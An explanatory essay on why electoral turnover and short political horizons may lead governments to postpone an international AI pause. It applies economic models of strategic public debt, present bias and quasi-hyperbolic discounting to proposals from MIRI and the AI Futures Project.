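# Electoral turnover and short political horizons as a source of government delay on AI risk

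## Pause costs, election dates and the idea of present bias

Elected governments hold office for a few years at a time, and many of their decisions take longer than that to produce benefits. A short political horizon is the tendency to give little weight to what happens after the next election. Economists have used the idea to explain public debt, neglected infrastructure and weak preparation for disasters. The incumbent, meaning the party or leader now in office, spends money and loses popularity by taking a precaution. If electoral turnover (the replacement of one governing party or leader by another through elections) comes first, somebody else is in office when the benefit arrives. A government in that position can act as if it were impatient even when its leaders and voters are not.

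Proposals for an AI pause raise this problem sharply. An AI pause is a government-imposed halt or cap on training more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until a safety condition is met. One of the most fully drafted proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would limit the arithmetic used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1,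 a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Existing systems could stay in use, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

The AI Futures Project, a research group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a shorter pause and wants the United States and China to cooperate on it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Under the group's Plan A, as the economist Li Gan summarizes it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such a deal could hold. Even this pause is longer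 than a presidential term. An American president who signed in 2029 would have to leave office by January 2037, before the pause was half over.

### When the costs and benefits fall

The costs of a pause start at once. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate how AI data center construction has affected growth. Construction alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Construction and the accompanying stock market boom together had added about 0.6 percent to GDP, and unemployment was about 0.3 points lower as a result. The model is roughly symmetric, so an end to both would roughly reverse these effects, and faster than they built up. Furman warns that this model is one of several possible approaches. Many chips would also keep serving customers if training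 halted, so his figures give a sense of scale, not a forecast of a pause's effects.

These figures are modest for a national economy, but voters can see them within a term of office. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in a year. Business investment rose at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, and AI spending drove much of the growth. Five days before the midterm elections, President Trump cited the numbers on his way to a rally and told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

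Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up useful AI capabilities and cede the American lead. Customers would also lose, by an amount that depends heavily on the period counted. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the training of stronger systems. Under one policy, the company first does only safety research, then follows its normal course of development after that delay, putting all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, but all of it over the first two. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project and most of the other inputs are assumptions,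 so the absolute figures deserve little trust. The gap between the two-year and five-year losses does carry over to politics, because a politician who looks only two years ahead sees only the loss.

The benefit of a pause is a lower chance of catastrophe, and it comes late. In the scenario behind both of Gan's papers, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A pause imposed before then gives little protection in its early months. Its value also depends on what people do with the time. Gan separates the danger of running a model of a given ability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause suspends only the danger from training, which returns in full when training resumes unless researchers have learned something in the meantime.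 If they learn nothing, the pause just adds months of exposure to the danger of running existing models.

Voters would also have trouble recognizing that a pause had succeeded. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. If that estimate is right and a pause removes the risk entirely, there is a 90 percent chance that extinction would not have happened anyway and a 10 percent chance that the pause prevented it. Either way, voters looking back would see slower growth and an uneventful decade.

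Scher and colleagues nevertheless argue against waiting to pause until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to police its use as well as further training, which is more invasive. Chips also spread and methods improve. By one estimate the paper cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 over a four-year term, so a government that leaves the problem to its successor makes it harder to solve.

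### Discounting, impatience and preference reversal

Economists compare costs now with benefits later using a discount factor, d, which is the weight citizens give to a benefit one term from now relative to the same benefit today. If d is 0.85 for a four-year term, citizens discount future benefits by about 4 percent a year. A benefit worth 100 today is then worth 85 if it arrives in one term, 72 in two terms and 61 in three.

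A low d means plain impatience, which is heavy discounting at a constant rate. It leads to steady neglect, without changes of mind. Someone with d = 0.5 will turn down a pause that costs 10 in the term a government imposes it and yields 13 one term later, since 0.5 × 13 is only 6.5. The same person would also turn it down if asked a term in advance, because the extra wait shrinks the cost and the benefit in the same proportion.

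Present bias, by contrast, is an extra penalty on everything later than now. The idea goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagined a consumer who draws up the best possible spending plan and is free to reconsider it later. The paper showed that the consumer generally won't keep to the plan, even if every expectation about the future is borne out. The exception is a consumer who discounts at a constant rate, for whom the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

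Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, supplied the formula most economists now use. They were thinking of generations, each of which cares about its descendants but imperfectly. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the formula to a single person at odds with his or her own later selves, and called it quasi-hyperbolic discounting, because it imitates the hyperbola-like curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. The weights on this term, the next term and the terms after that are

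1, bd, bd², bd³, …

where b, the present-bias factor, lies between 0 and 1. If b = 1 there is no present bias and the weights are the ordinary ones. With d = 0.85 and b = 0.75 they are 1, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.46. The drop from now to next term is steep, and every later step is the ordinary 15 percent. The value of b is only for illustration, though a gap between short and long horizons is common in studies of individuals. Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, cites estimates of people's short-run discount rates that run from 11 to 91 percent a year, against long-run rates between 0.1 and 3.8 percent.

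Suppose a government with these weights considers, one term in advance, the pause that costs 10 and yields 13 a term later. Both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so b applies to both and cancels out. With only ordinary discounting between one term and the next, the benefit is worth 0.85 × 13 = 11.05, which is more than 10, so the government plans to pause next term. When next term arrives, the cost is immediate and b applies only to the benefit. The benefit is now worth 0.75 × 11.05 = 8.29, which is less than 10, so the government drops the plan.

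A preference reversal occurs when a government wants to take a costly step next term but no longer wants to when that term arrives, even though it has learned nothing new. That last condition matters for AI because news comes monthly. If a government shelves a pause because researchers have found that the danger is smaller than previously thought, its decision is not evidence of present bias.

With these numbers and a cost of 10, the government plans a pause and then postpones it only if the benefit is between about 11.8 and 15.7. A larger benefit is enough for it to go through with the pause when the time comes, and a smaller one is too little for it to plan a pause at all. Within that range, postponement can repeat indefinitely, because next term's government, with the same weights, will again find that the following term is the right time to begin. Laibson's example is a person who wants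 to start an aggressive savings plan next year and, when next year comes, wants to put it off for another. Harstad finds the same pattern in climate policy, where people want low emissions in ten or twenty years and, once those years have passed, want to wait again.

Strotz saw two sensible responses for a person who knows he will be tempted to abandon his plans. He can bind himself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or he can choose a less ambitious plan that he will keep. A government has the further problem that the opposition may be in power when its plan has to be carried out.

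### Three routes to a short horizon

Governments can come to behave this way for different reasons, and the reasons are easy to run together.

A party that cares less about public benefits when its rivals are in office will discount any benefits that would arrive after an election it might lose. Under some conditions, this risk of losing office is enough to make government decisions present-biased, even when no voter or politician has that bias. The effect doesn't require shortsighted voters or an incumbent who is trying to please them.

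The hope of re-election can also lead an incumbent to delay. Voters judge a government on what they can see by election day. A leader who privately thinks a pause is worth the slower growth may still put it off, because voters will notice the slower growth but not a catastrophe that the pause prevented. In the extreme case, the leader panders, choosing the policy voters currently favor despite having better information that supports a different one. A final term removes this motive for delay but can strengthen the one that comes from expecting to leave office.

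The voters themselves may instead be impatient. Harstad argues that a government would then follow them, because politicians have the same habits of mind and must answer to the electorate. He adds, from earlier theoretical work, that collective decisions will be inconsistent over time when citizens discount at different rates, even if each citizen's rate is constant. For example, if one citizen has a discount factor of 0.9 per term and another has 0.6, the average weight is 0.75 for a benefit next term and 0.585 for one the term after, which is 78 percent of 0.75. The pair discount the first step by 25 percent and the next by 22 percent, because the patient citizen's weight dominates as the horizon lengthens. This is a mild form of the declining discount rate that Strotz warned about.

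Inaction alone does not show that governments are leaving the cost of an AI pause to their successors, as these mechanisms might predict, because a government may also delay if it judges a pause to be a mistake. The US administration has said as much. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, in remarks quoted by the think tank Center for American Progress (2026). Days later, Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and he did not want to give up the American edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

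The argument has some force against a pause by one country, and advocates of an international halt accept part of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Gan gets twelve months in an illustrative calculation. The argument is weaker against a pause that both countries join and can verify, which is what Scher and colleagues propose. But a government can sincerely believe the argument, and more patience would not change its decision. If it puts the benefit of the pause in the example at 11 instead of 13, it will refuse both a term ahead and when the term arrives, even with b = 1 and no election to lose.

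## Debt as a way to burden or restrain the next government

In the late 1980s, economists studying public debt worked out how the prospect of defeat changes policy. The standard theory, published by Robert Barro in 1979, treats debt as a buffer. Taxes discourage work, and the damage grows faster than the tax rate, so a government does best to keep the rate steady, borrow in wars and recessions, and repay afterwards. Many governments have borrowed far more regularly than that. *The Political Economy of Government Debt* (Alesina and Passalacqua, 2015) cites a count of budget deficits from 1960 to 2011. The United States ran one in 92 percent of those years, Italy and Portugal in every year, and Norway in 4 percent. The count is not adjusted for the business cycle, but recessions alone can hardly explain a deficit every year for half a century.

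An older explanation for deficits was that voters enjoy the spending and overlook the taxes that must follow. Alesina and Perotti (1994), in *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits*, accept that voters make mistakes but see no reason why those mistakes should always favor deficits, or why they should have begun to cause problems only in the 1970s. Models of strategic debt, in which a government borrows to limit or shape what the next government can do, assume that voters fully understand the budget.

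### Borrowing against a rival's budget

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini 1987, published in a journal in 1990) models a country whose citizens differ only in which of two public goods they want, defense or welfare. Each group has its own party. Each term begins with an election that either party may win. The winner sets taxes, buys the public good its supporters want, and decides how much to borrow. It cannot dictate what its successor will tax or buy, but it can leave debt behind, and the model assumes that every government honors its predecessors' debts.

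Debt left to the next term means higher taxes and less government spending. Citizens pay the higher taxes whoever governs, but the incumbent's supporters feel the loss of spending only if their party is still in office, because otherwise the cut falls on a public good they don't want. The incumbent therefore counts the whole benefit of spending now but only part of the cost of repaying later, and that part shrinks as defeat becomes more likely. In Alesina and Tabellini's phrase, the incumbent can force its successor to "pay the bills". A planner certain of staying in office would balance the budget.

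A stripped-down version with two terms shows how large the effect can be. Leave out taxes, and give the government an income of 1 in each term and an interest rate of zero. A party gains the logarithm of its own spending when it is in office, so each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, and it gains nothing from its rival's spending. If the incumbent borrows x, it spends 1 + x in the first term. Whoever governs in the second term repays the debt and has 1 − x left. With a chance p of holding office in the second term, the incumbent chooses x to maximize

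log(1 + x) + p log(1 − x).

A little more borrowing adds 1/(1 + x) for each dollar now and takes away p/(1 − x) in expectation later. The incumbent stops where the two are equal, which is at

x = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

In this model, a government certain of re-election borrows nothing. With an even chance of re-election, it borrows a third of a term's income, so it spends 1.33 times a term's income in the first term and leaves 0.67 for the second. With a one-in-four chance, it borrows 0.6, spending 1.6 and leaving 0.4. Second-term spending is always p times first-term spending, where p is the probability of re-election.

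Nobody in this example discounts the future, but the chance of holding office acts as a discount factor. A party with an even chance of losing behaves just as a permanent government would if its d were 0.5. With only two terms, the example can't distinguish plain impatience from present bias, because the difference appears only when a government compares one future term with another.

The opposition also loses more from the borrowing than the incumbent gains. At even odds of re-election, the incumbent expects to gain 0.085 on the logarithmic scale compared with a balanced budget. The opposition expects to lose 0.203, because it gets nothing from the extra spending in the first term and has an even chance of governing on a reduced budget in the second.

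The incumbent in Alesina and Tabellini's model does not borrow to win votes. It takes its chance of defeat as given and spends accordingly. Given the same debt, both parties would set the same taxes and spend the same amount, so voters choose between them only on which good they would buy, and p does not depend on x. Other economists have modeled debt as a way to win elections. Alesina and Perotti describe a model by Aghion and Bolton in which a right-wing government borrows so that more citizens will own government bonds and fear a left-wing party that might default on them.

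### How much the parties must disagree

If both parties want the same public good, the bias toward borrowing disappears. Second-term spending is then worth log(1 − x) to the incumbent whoever wins, so its best choice is to borrow nothing (x = 0), whatever the value of p. Fear of defeat changes the budget only if the incumbent expects its successor to spend the money on something the incumbent values less.

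When parties disagree only partly about spending, a government that expects to lose office may have no reason to borrow. Suppose the defense party would put 80 percent of the budget into defense and 20 percent into welfare, while its rival would do the reverse. Each party's gain is now an average of the logarithms of spending on the two programs, weighted 80 to 20 toward the one it prefers. If the next government inherits a debt of 10 percent of income, either party will cut both programs by 10 percent. The defense party loses the same amount from that cut under its rival as it would in office, so it has no reason to borrow, even if its chance of re-election is only one in four.

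*Voting on the Budget Deficit* (Tabellini and Alesina 1988) derives the general condition under which an incumbent borrows. Let u′ be the value of one more dollar of spending on a good, and let R = −u″/u′ measure how quickly that value falls as spending rises. When parties divide the budget between both goods, the incumbent borrows if u′/R rises with spending. This ratio rises for the square root, so the incumbent borrows. It is constant for the logarithm, which is the borderline case, and falls for functions that flatten out faster, so the incumbent leaves a surplus for those.

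An incumbent who may lose office has reasons both to borrow and to save. Borrowing shrinks the rival's budget, leaving less room for the kind of spending on which the parties differ. But the incumbent's supporters already fare badly during a rival's term, and savings would make that term easier for them.

Rigid budgets restore the bias toward borrowing. Suppose the law reserves a fifth of income for each program. A welfare party facing a debt can no longer trim defense, which is already at the minimum, so the whole cut falls on welfare. With the same 80 to 20 weights, a small cut by the welfare party now hurts the defense party only a quarter as much as an equal cut it had to make itself. Alesina and Tabellini show that the more polarized the parties are, the more likely they are to run into such minimums, and hence to borrow too much. The bias depends on what the rival would cut if it had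 a little less money, so two parties with very different programs can still have little reason to borrow.

### A low spender and a high spender

Parties may also disagree about how much the government should spend in total. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public consumption and knows that its successor will want more. Such a government can use debt to restrain its successor's spending.

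As an invented example, suppose the conservative government wants to spend 1.0 per term and its successor wants to spend 1.5. With balanced budgets, taxes would be 1.0 and then 1.5. If the conservative government instead cuts taxes to 0.5 and borrows the rest, its successor has 0.5 to repay, and might respond by spending 1.3 and raising taxes to 1.8. Public spending in the second term is then between the levels the two governments want, as Persson and Svensson find in their model. But taxes jump from 0.5 to 1.8, which does more damage than a steadier rate would.

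Whether the conservative government thinks this worthwhile depends on how stubborn it is, in the sense of the paper's title. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, describes a stubborn government as one that puts more weight on reaching its preferred level of spending than on the harm from uneven taxes. Persson and Svensson show that a conservative government more stubborn than its successor will borrow more than it would if it expected to stay in power. A high-spending government that expects a frugal successor will instead raise taxes and leave a surplus, so that the successor will find it easier to spend.

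Both models imply that strategic behavior grows with the disagreement between the parties and with the likelihood of defeat. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a government of any ideology borrows more when it fears defeat, while in Persson and Svensson's, a high-spending government of the left borrows less. Pettersson Lidbom's data from Swedish local governments favor the second prediction.

The debt that the United States built up in peacetime in the 1980s under Ronald Reagan, a conservative president, inspired much of this work. Alesina and Tabellini open their paper with a *New York Times* passage from January 1987, according to which Reagan secretly loved the deficit because it discouraged new social spending. Both models predict heavy borrowing by a conservative government, so this case cannot settle which is right.

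Barro's explanation was instead that the government expected a temporary military build-up to win the Cold War and the savings afterwards to pay off the debt. Alesina and Perotti object that almost any deficit can look sensible if the economist is free to choose what the government expected. Later figures also count against Barro's explanation, since US debt rose from 33 percent of GDP in 1980 to 57 percent in 2000, although military spending fell sharply after the Cold War ended (Yared 2018, *Rising Government Debt*).

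### Why voters refuse a rule they favor

Polls in the 1980s found that large majorities of Americans supported a balanced-budget amendment, while far fewer supported any particular tax increase or spending cut. Tabellini and Alesina offer an explanation that does not assume voters are confused. Their model has no parties, and citizens vote directly on how to divide the budget and how much to borrow. The median voter, who has as many citizens on one side as on the other, casts the deciding vote. Today's median voter cannot be sure that the next one will have the same preferences, and so may want to borrow for the same reason as a party that fears defeat.

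The two-term example shows why the same people would welcome a rule. Suppose the parties have to agree on x before they know who will govern in either term, and each has an even chance in both. Each party's expected gain is then

½ log(1 + x) + ½ log(1 − x) = ½ log(1 − x²),

which is highest at x = 0. Everybody wants a balanced budget. Once the first election is over, the winner wants to borrow a third of a term's income.

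Delaying the start of the rule would not help if a simple majority can repeal it. A majority is willing to bind later majorities, so it would pass an amendment that takes effect after its own time. The next majority would then repeal the amendment for the same reasons that the first exempted itself. Tabellini and Alesina call such a rule efficient in advance but not durable. This reversal resembles that of a person with present bias, although none of the voters in the model is biased towards the present.

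Requiring a large majority to repeal the rule would make it last, but would also make it hard to suspend in an unforeseen emergency. Governments have increasingly accepted some form of this tradeoff. By Yared's count, 7 countries had rules limiting deficits, spending or revenue in 1990, and 92 had them in 2015. Yared thinks that polarization, less certain elections and aging populations can explain the long rise of debt in rich countries. In his account, governments want to be irresponsible themselves while hoping that later ones will be responsible.

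### Investment that a rival would inherit

A government can burden its successor without borrowing. *Barriers to investment in polarized societies* (Azzimonti 2009, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011) rules out public debt and studies private investment. In the model, a country has two regions, each with its own party. The party in office taxes investment in both regions but builds parks, schools and other local amenities only in its own. Higher taxes now reduce future capital, which leaves the next government less income to tax. If the incumbent expects to lose, part of that shortfall will fall on amenities in the other region, which its supporters never use. It therefore taxes and spends too much, and citizens respond by investing too little.

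In a special case that Azzimonti solves exactly, the government spends a constant share of national output. If the capital share is one third, the discount factor is 0.85, capital wears out within a term, and citizens give public and private goods equal weight, her formula puts investment at 12.5 percent of output for an incumbent certain of re-election and 10.5 percent for one with even chances. Long-run output is about 8 percent lower with even chances. Polarization in this model is the weight that citizens give to public goods, because the regions disagree about those goods. If that weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two investment shares are 16.1 and 15.0 percent, so the prospect of defeat lowers investment by about half as much.

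Permanent rule would solve only part of the problem. A party that never loses power invests more in the future, but the other region never gets its parks, and the party still taxes investment at a higher rate than an even-handed government limited to the same tax would choose.

Azzimonti's model is closer to the case of precautions than the debt models are, because it concerns a sacrifice today that makes the country better off later. The incumbent neglects the future partly because its rival would control some of the proceeds. This reasoning applies most naturally to monetary benefits, which the next government can direct to its own supporters.

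### From debts to postponed precautions

An AI pause would slow growth and reduce tax revenue in whichever term a government imposed it. If the incumbent pauses now, its own programs shrink for certain. If the pause comes next term, they shrink only if the incumbent stays in office, which has probability p. Otherwise the loss falls on the rival's programs. The incumbent therefore has a reason to prefer the later date, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model. This holds even if both parties fear a catastrophe equally, as long as they disagree about where the last dollar of public money should go.

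The benefit of a pause fits the model less well. Supporters of the defense party get nothing from a welfare program, but they would benefit from averting a catastrophe whichever party was in office. If parties value safety equally in and out of government, the prospect of losing office gives them no reason to discount it. The model produces a bias on the benefit side as well only if a party cares less about public benefits when its rival is in charge.

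The larger difference is that debt constrains a successor in a way that delay does not. Borrowing has this effect because, as Tabellini and Alesina point out, today's majority can make later ones repay even though it cannot control what they buy. They suggest that this may be because bondholders would fight a default. The power is limited in a version of the model that Alesina and Perotti describe, where default is possible but costly and the incumbent can leave only as much debt as its successor would rather service than default on.

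Debt obliges the next government to repay it, but a postponed pause leaves that government free to impose the pause or put it off again. In the two-term example, an incumbent with even odds that borrows a third of a term's income knows that its successor will have 0.67 of a term's income left to spend. An incumbent that postpones a pause does not know whether any government will ever impose it, and if none does, its own supporters remain exposed to the danger. Delay also does not restrain a rival in the way that Persson and Svensson's conservative government intends its debt to, because the rival inherits every option the incumbent had, though on worse terms if the technology has advanced.

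A precaution that later governments could not easily undo would be more like debt. Tabellini and Alesina cite work by Amihai Glazer showing that voters unsure of future majorities choose too many long-lived public projects, because these outlast a change of majority. A cautious government that expected an incautious successor might hurry to adopt such a precaution for the same reason. With an ordinary postponement, the incumbent's choice depends on what it expects the next government to do, and that government will have to make the same guess about its own successor.

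## How the risk of losing office produces present bias

In *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, the economist Manuel Amador (2004) argues that countries repay foreign debts because their politicians cannot save and will want to borrow again. A country that could save abroad could at some point default, save what it would have repaid, and end up better off, so lenders ought to foresee this and refuse it credit. But when parties alternate in office, an incumbent who is unlikely to stay there discounts the near future heavily. The incumbent also realizes that whoever governs later will be just as impatient and will run down any savings. Amador shows that these politicians face a problem equivalent to that of a consumer with hyperbolic discounting.

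### From election odds to a discount factor

*Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) builds a model of economic growth on this idea. Aguiar and Amador assume that a party values public spending more when it is in office than when it is out. Here, a benefit worth 1 to a party in office is worth w, the out-of-office weight, to the same party in opposition. (Aguiar and Amador set the opposition's value at 1 and multiply the incumbent's by a premium, which is 1/w.) Citizens have a constant discount factor d. Today's incumbent holds office in each later term with probability p, whoever governs in the meantime.

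A benefit of 1 that arrives this term is worth 1 to the incumbent. If the benefit arrives next term, it is worth d if the party is still in office and wd if it is not, so its expected value is

d × [p + (1 − p)w].

If it arrives a term later, the expected value is d² times the same bracket, because the party's chance of holding office is again p. The incumbent's weights on this term and later ones are therefore 1, bd, bd², and so on, with

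b = p + (1 − p)w.

These are the weights of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, although no citizen in the model has a present bias. The extra penalty arises because the party is certain to govern in the current term but may not govern in later ones. It is equally unsure of governing in any two later terms, so it discounts one against the other just as a citizen would.

If a party has even odds of staying in office (p = 0.5) and cares half as much about public benefits in opposition (w = 0.5), b is 0.75. If it cares nothing for them in opposition (w = 0), b equals p, which is 0.5 at even odds. In the two-term debt example, w was 0 because each party gained nothing from its rival's spending. A party has no present bias if it is certain to stay in office (p = 1) or cares just as much about public benefits in opposition (w = 1).

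The formula is equivalent to 1 − b = (1 − p)(1 − w), so the penalty on the future is the chance of losing office multiplied by the loss of concern that comes with losing it. A fairly secure government in a bitterly divided country (p = 0.9, w = 0) and an insecure one in a country with broad agreement (p = 0.5, w = 0.8) both have b = 0.9.

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, reaches the same formula even for a benefit that a party values equally in and out of office, such as a stable climate. Only money is worth more to a party in office, because it can direct the money to its favorite projects. Suppose a pause costs 10 in public money and yields safety worth 11 a term later, whoever governs. Money is worth half as much to a party in opposition, the incumbent has an even chance of keeping office, and d is 0.85. Pausing now is worth 0.85 × 11 − 10 = −0.65 to the incumbent,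 so it refuses. A pause next term has an expected cost of only 7.5, because the party may be in opposition by then and value the money less. That later pause is worth 0.85 × (0.85 × 11 − 7.5) = 1.57 today, so the incumbent favors it. Next term's incumbent will face the same figures, so it will also refuse to pause immediately and favor a pause one term later.

### Incumbency advantage

The formula is exact only if p is the same in every later term. In practice, a party in office may be more likely to win the next election than a party out of office. If an incumbent wins with probability 0.7 and an opposition party with probability 0.3, today's incumbent has a 0.7 chance of governing next term, a 0.58 chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) the term after that, and a 0.532 chance in the third term. The chance approaches one half in later terms. The table compares this case with even odds and with a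 leader who never returns after a defeat.

| Today's incumbent | Chance of office in the next three terms | Weight on a benefit in each | Factor for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party with even odds, w = 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75d, 0.75d², 0.75d³ | 0.75d, d, d |
| Party with an incumbency advantage, w = 0.5 | 0.70, 0.58, 0.532 | 0.85d, 0.79d², 0.766d³ | 0.85d, 0.93d, 0.97d |
| Leader who never returns, w = 0 | 0.70, 0.49, 0.343 | 0.70d, 0.49d², 0.343d³ | 0.70d, 0.70d, 0.70d |

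An incumbency advantage spreads a party's extra penalty on the future over several terms, whereas at even odds the whole penalty falls on the step from this term to the next. A likely win at the next election makes next term more like the present one, so the penalty on that first step is smaller. But the party is less sure of holding office in each later term than in the one before, so it applies an extra penalty at each of those steps as well. In the long run, the extra penalties add up to about 25 percent with or without the advantage.

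At even odds, a government abandons a plan only when payment is due. With an incumbency advantage, it can withdraw support earlier. Suppose a measure costs 10 and yields 12.4 a term later, with d = 0.85 and both amounts weighted by office. Two terms before payment, the incumbent compares the cost of 10 with a benefit of 0.97 × 0.85 × 12.4 = 10.2, and approves. One term before payment, the incumbent no longer supports the measure because the benefit is worth only 9.8. When payment is due, it is worth 9.0.

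Aguiar and Amador argue that a government's patience depends on how far its prospects at the next election exceed its party's long-run chance of holding power, so better prospects do not necessarily make it more patient. If the long-run chance is low, even a secure spell in office may be the party's last, which gives it more reason to spend while it can. Aguiar and Amador note that governments change about as often in Asia as in Latin America, but that coups and other major changes of government are much more common in Latin America. They infer that an incumbent's chance of keeping office is similar in the two regions, but that being in office matters more in Latin America.

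The leader in the last row of the table wins each election with probability 0.7, leaves politics after a defeat and does not care what happens afterwards. This leader discounts every step by the same factor, 0.7d, and so is impatient but not present-biased. The risk of defeat produces present bias only if the loser keeps some stake in later terms, either through a chance of returning to office or by caring about public benefits while out of it.

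### Slow progress instead of permanent neglect

In Aguiar and Amador's growth model, present bias has different long-run effects from plain impatience. The government of a small country can seize investors' profits or default on its foreign debt at any time, so investors put in only as much capital as the government will not be tempted to take. A large debt makes the temptation stronger, so the country has to pay down its debt to attract more capital. That requires cutting public spending now, and each incumbent would prefer to make the cuts later.

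If citizens are more impatient than world financial markets and office makes no difference to parties, investment settles permanently below its efficient level. In the simplest version of the model, it reaches this lower level within one term because all governments agree on how to weigh one term against the next.

If citizens discount at the market interest rate but governments are present-biased, investment reaches its efficient level in the long run for any b above zero. Each incumbent weighs distant terms against one another as citizens do, and is willing to support a path that ends at the efficient level. Progress is slow because a government loses by saving when its turn comes, even though all its predecessors thought the sacrifice worthwhile.

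In the version with a simple solution, an incumbency advantage slows investment overall, even though it softens the first step of discounting. The share of the remaining income gap that closes each term is roughly b × (1 − a), where a is the incumbent's chance of winning minus an opposition party's, and b depends on the long-run chance of holding office. With b = 0.75 and no incumbency advantage, the gap closes by 75 percent a term, which leaves 2 percent of it after three terms. If the incumbent instead has a 0.7 chance of winning and the opposition party 0.3, a is 0.4 and the gap closes by only 45 percent a term, which leaves 17 percent after three terms.

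In their main calculations, Aguiar and Amador set b to one third, one fifth and one seventh. With five-year terms, these values close 27, 16 and 11 percent of the gap per term, within the range that studies of economic growth have found. They chose the values to fit growth rates and did not measure how much parties care about spending in and out of office. Two evenly matched parties could not have a b below one half, so these values must represent several competing parties, an incumbency advantage, or both.

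The recovery in the long run depends on punishment from outside the country. A government that defaults or seizes capital permanently loses access to international finance, and this threat keeps incumbents on the path. Without it, present bias can be hard to tell from impatience. Aguiar and Amador cite work by Robert Barro on a closed economy in which households are present-biased and cannot commit themselves. Under standard assumptions, this economy grows exactly as one with consistent households and a lower discount factor would. For b = 0.75 and d = 0.85, that factor is 0.81. An economist could not tell the two economies apart from investment alone, and would need to compare what people planned with what they did.

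### Investing to change a successor's choice

An incumbent who expects later governments to abandon a plan can try to make it more attractive to them. *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (Harstad 2020) studies how politicians who fear losing power or discount hyperbolically would use technology to do this.

In the first section's example, with b = 0.75 and d = 0.85, today's government wants a measure that costs 10 next term and yields 13 a term later, but next term's government will refuse it. Suppose research today would cut the cost from 10 to 8. The next government values the benefit at 8.29, so it would then go ahead. If today's government expected the measure to pass anyway, it would pay up to 1.28 for the research, the value it places today on saving 2 next term. But the measure will pass only with the research, so the research is worth 1.94 to today's government, about 50% more.

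Whether a technology deserves this extra support depends on how it affects later choices. In the 2015 version of the paper, Harstad distinguishes three kinds of investment in climate policy. Clean-energy equipment makes it cheaper to cut emissions, so today's government should subsidize it beyond its ordinary value. Drilling equipment makes cuts more expensive, so the government should tax it. The third kind is adaptation, such as building infrastructure to withstand higher seas. Adaptation is useful in itself, but it reduces the harm from pollution, which gives a later government less reason to cut emissions. A government worried about its successors' choices would therefore invest less in adaptation than its direct benefits justify, a result Harstad concedes may seem provocative.

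Support should also be larger for technologies at earlier stages of the supply chain. Basic research makes it cheaper to build wind turbines, and turbines make it cheaper to cut emissions, so research influences more later decisions. This result depends on the pattern of discounting. When each unit of progress at one stage makes possible one more unit at the next without raising its cost, the best subsidy is 1/b − 1 at every stage before the last. With b = 0.75, that is 33 percent for both turbines and research. The subsidy is larger at earlier stages only if the step factors keep rising with the horizon, as they do under an incumbency advantage. With odds of 0.7 and 0.3, Harstad's formula gives 9 percent for turbines and 14 percent for the research behind them, and approaches 18 percent for still earlier stages.

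These results assume that the government foresees how its successors will act and cannot bind them directly. They also require a delay before the technology is ready, because otherwise the same government would decide both whether to build it and whether to use it. There must be a further delay before using it pays off, because otherwise the next government would need no encouragement. The subsidies are measured against a market in which investors already collect the full return, so they come on top of the usual subsidies for benefits that go to other people. In the published version, Harstad finds that the political motive can justify subsidies about as large as those usual ones, and that the two motives together justify more than the sum of what each justifies alone.

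A government that follows this advice may still postpone the costly step. Harstad begins the 2015 paper with a speech in which President George W. Bush rejected sudden cuts in emissions and called for investment in new technology. In the model, present-biased governments likewise spend relatively more on research and relatively less on the final step, which is cutting emissions.

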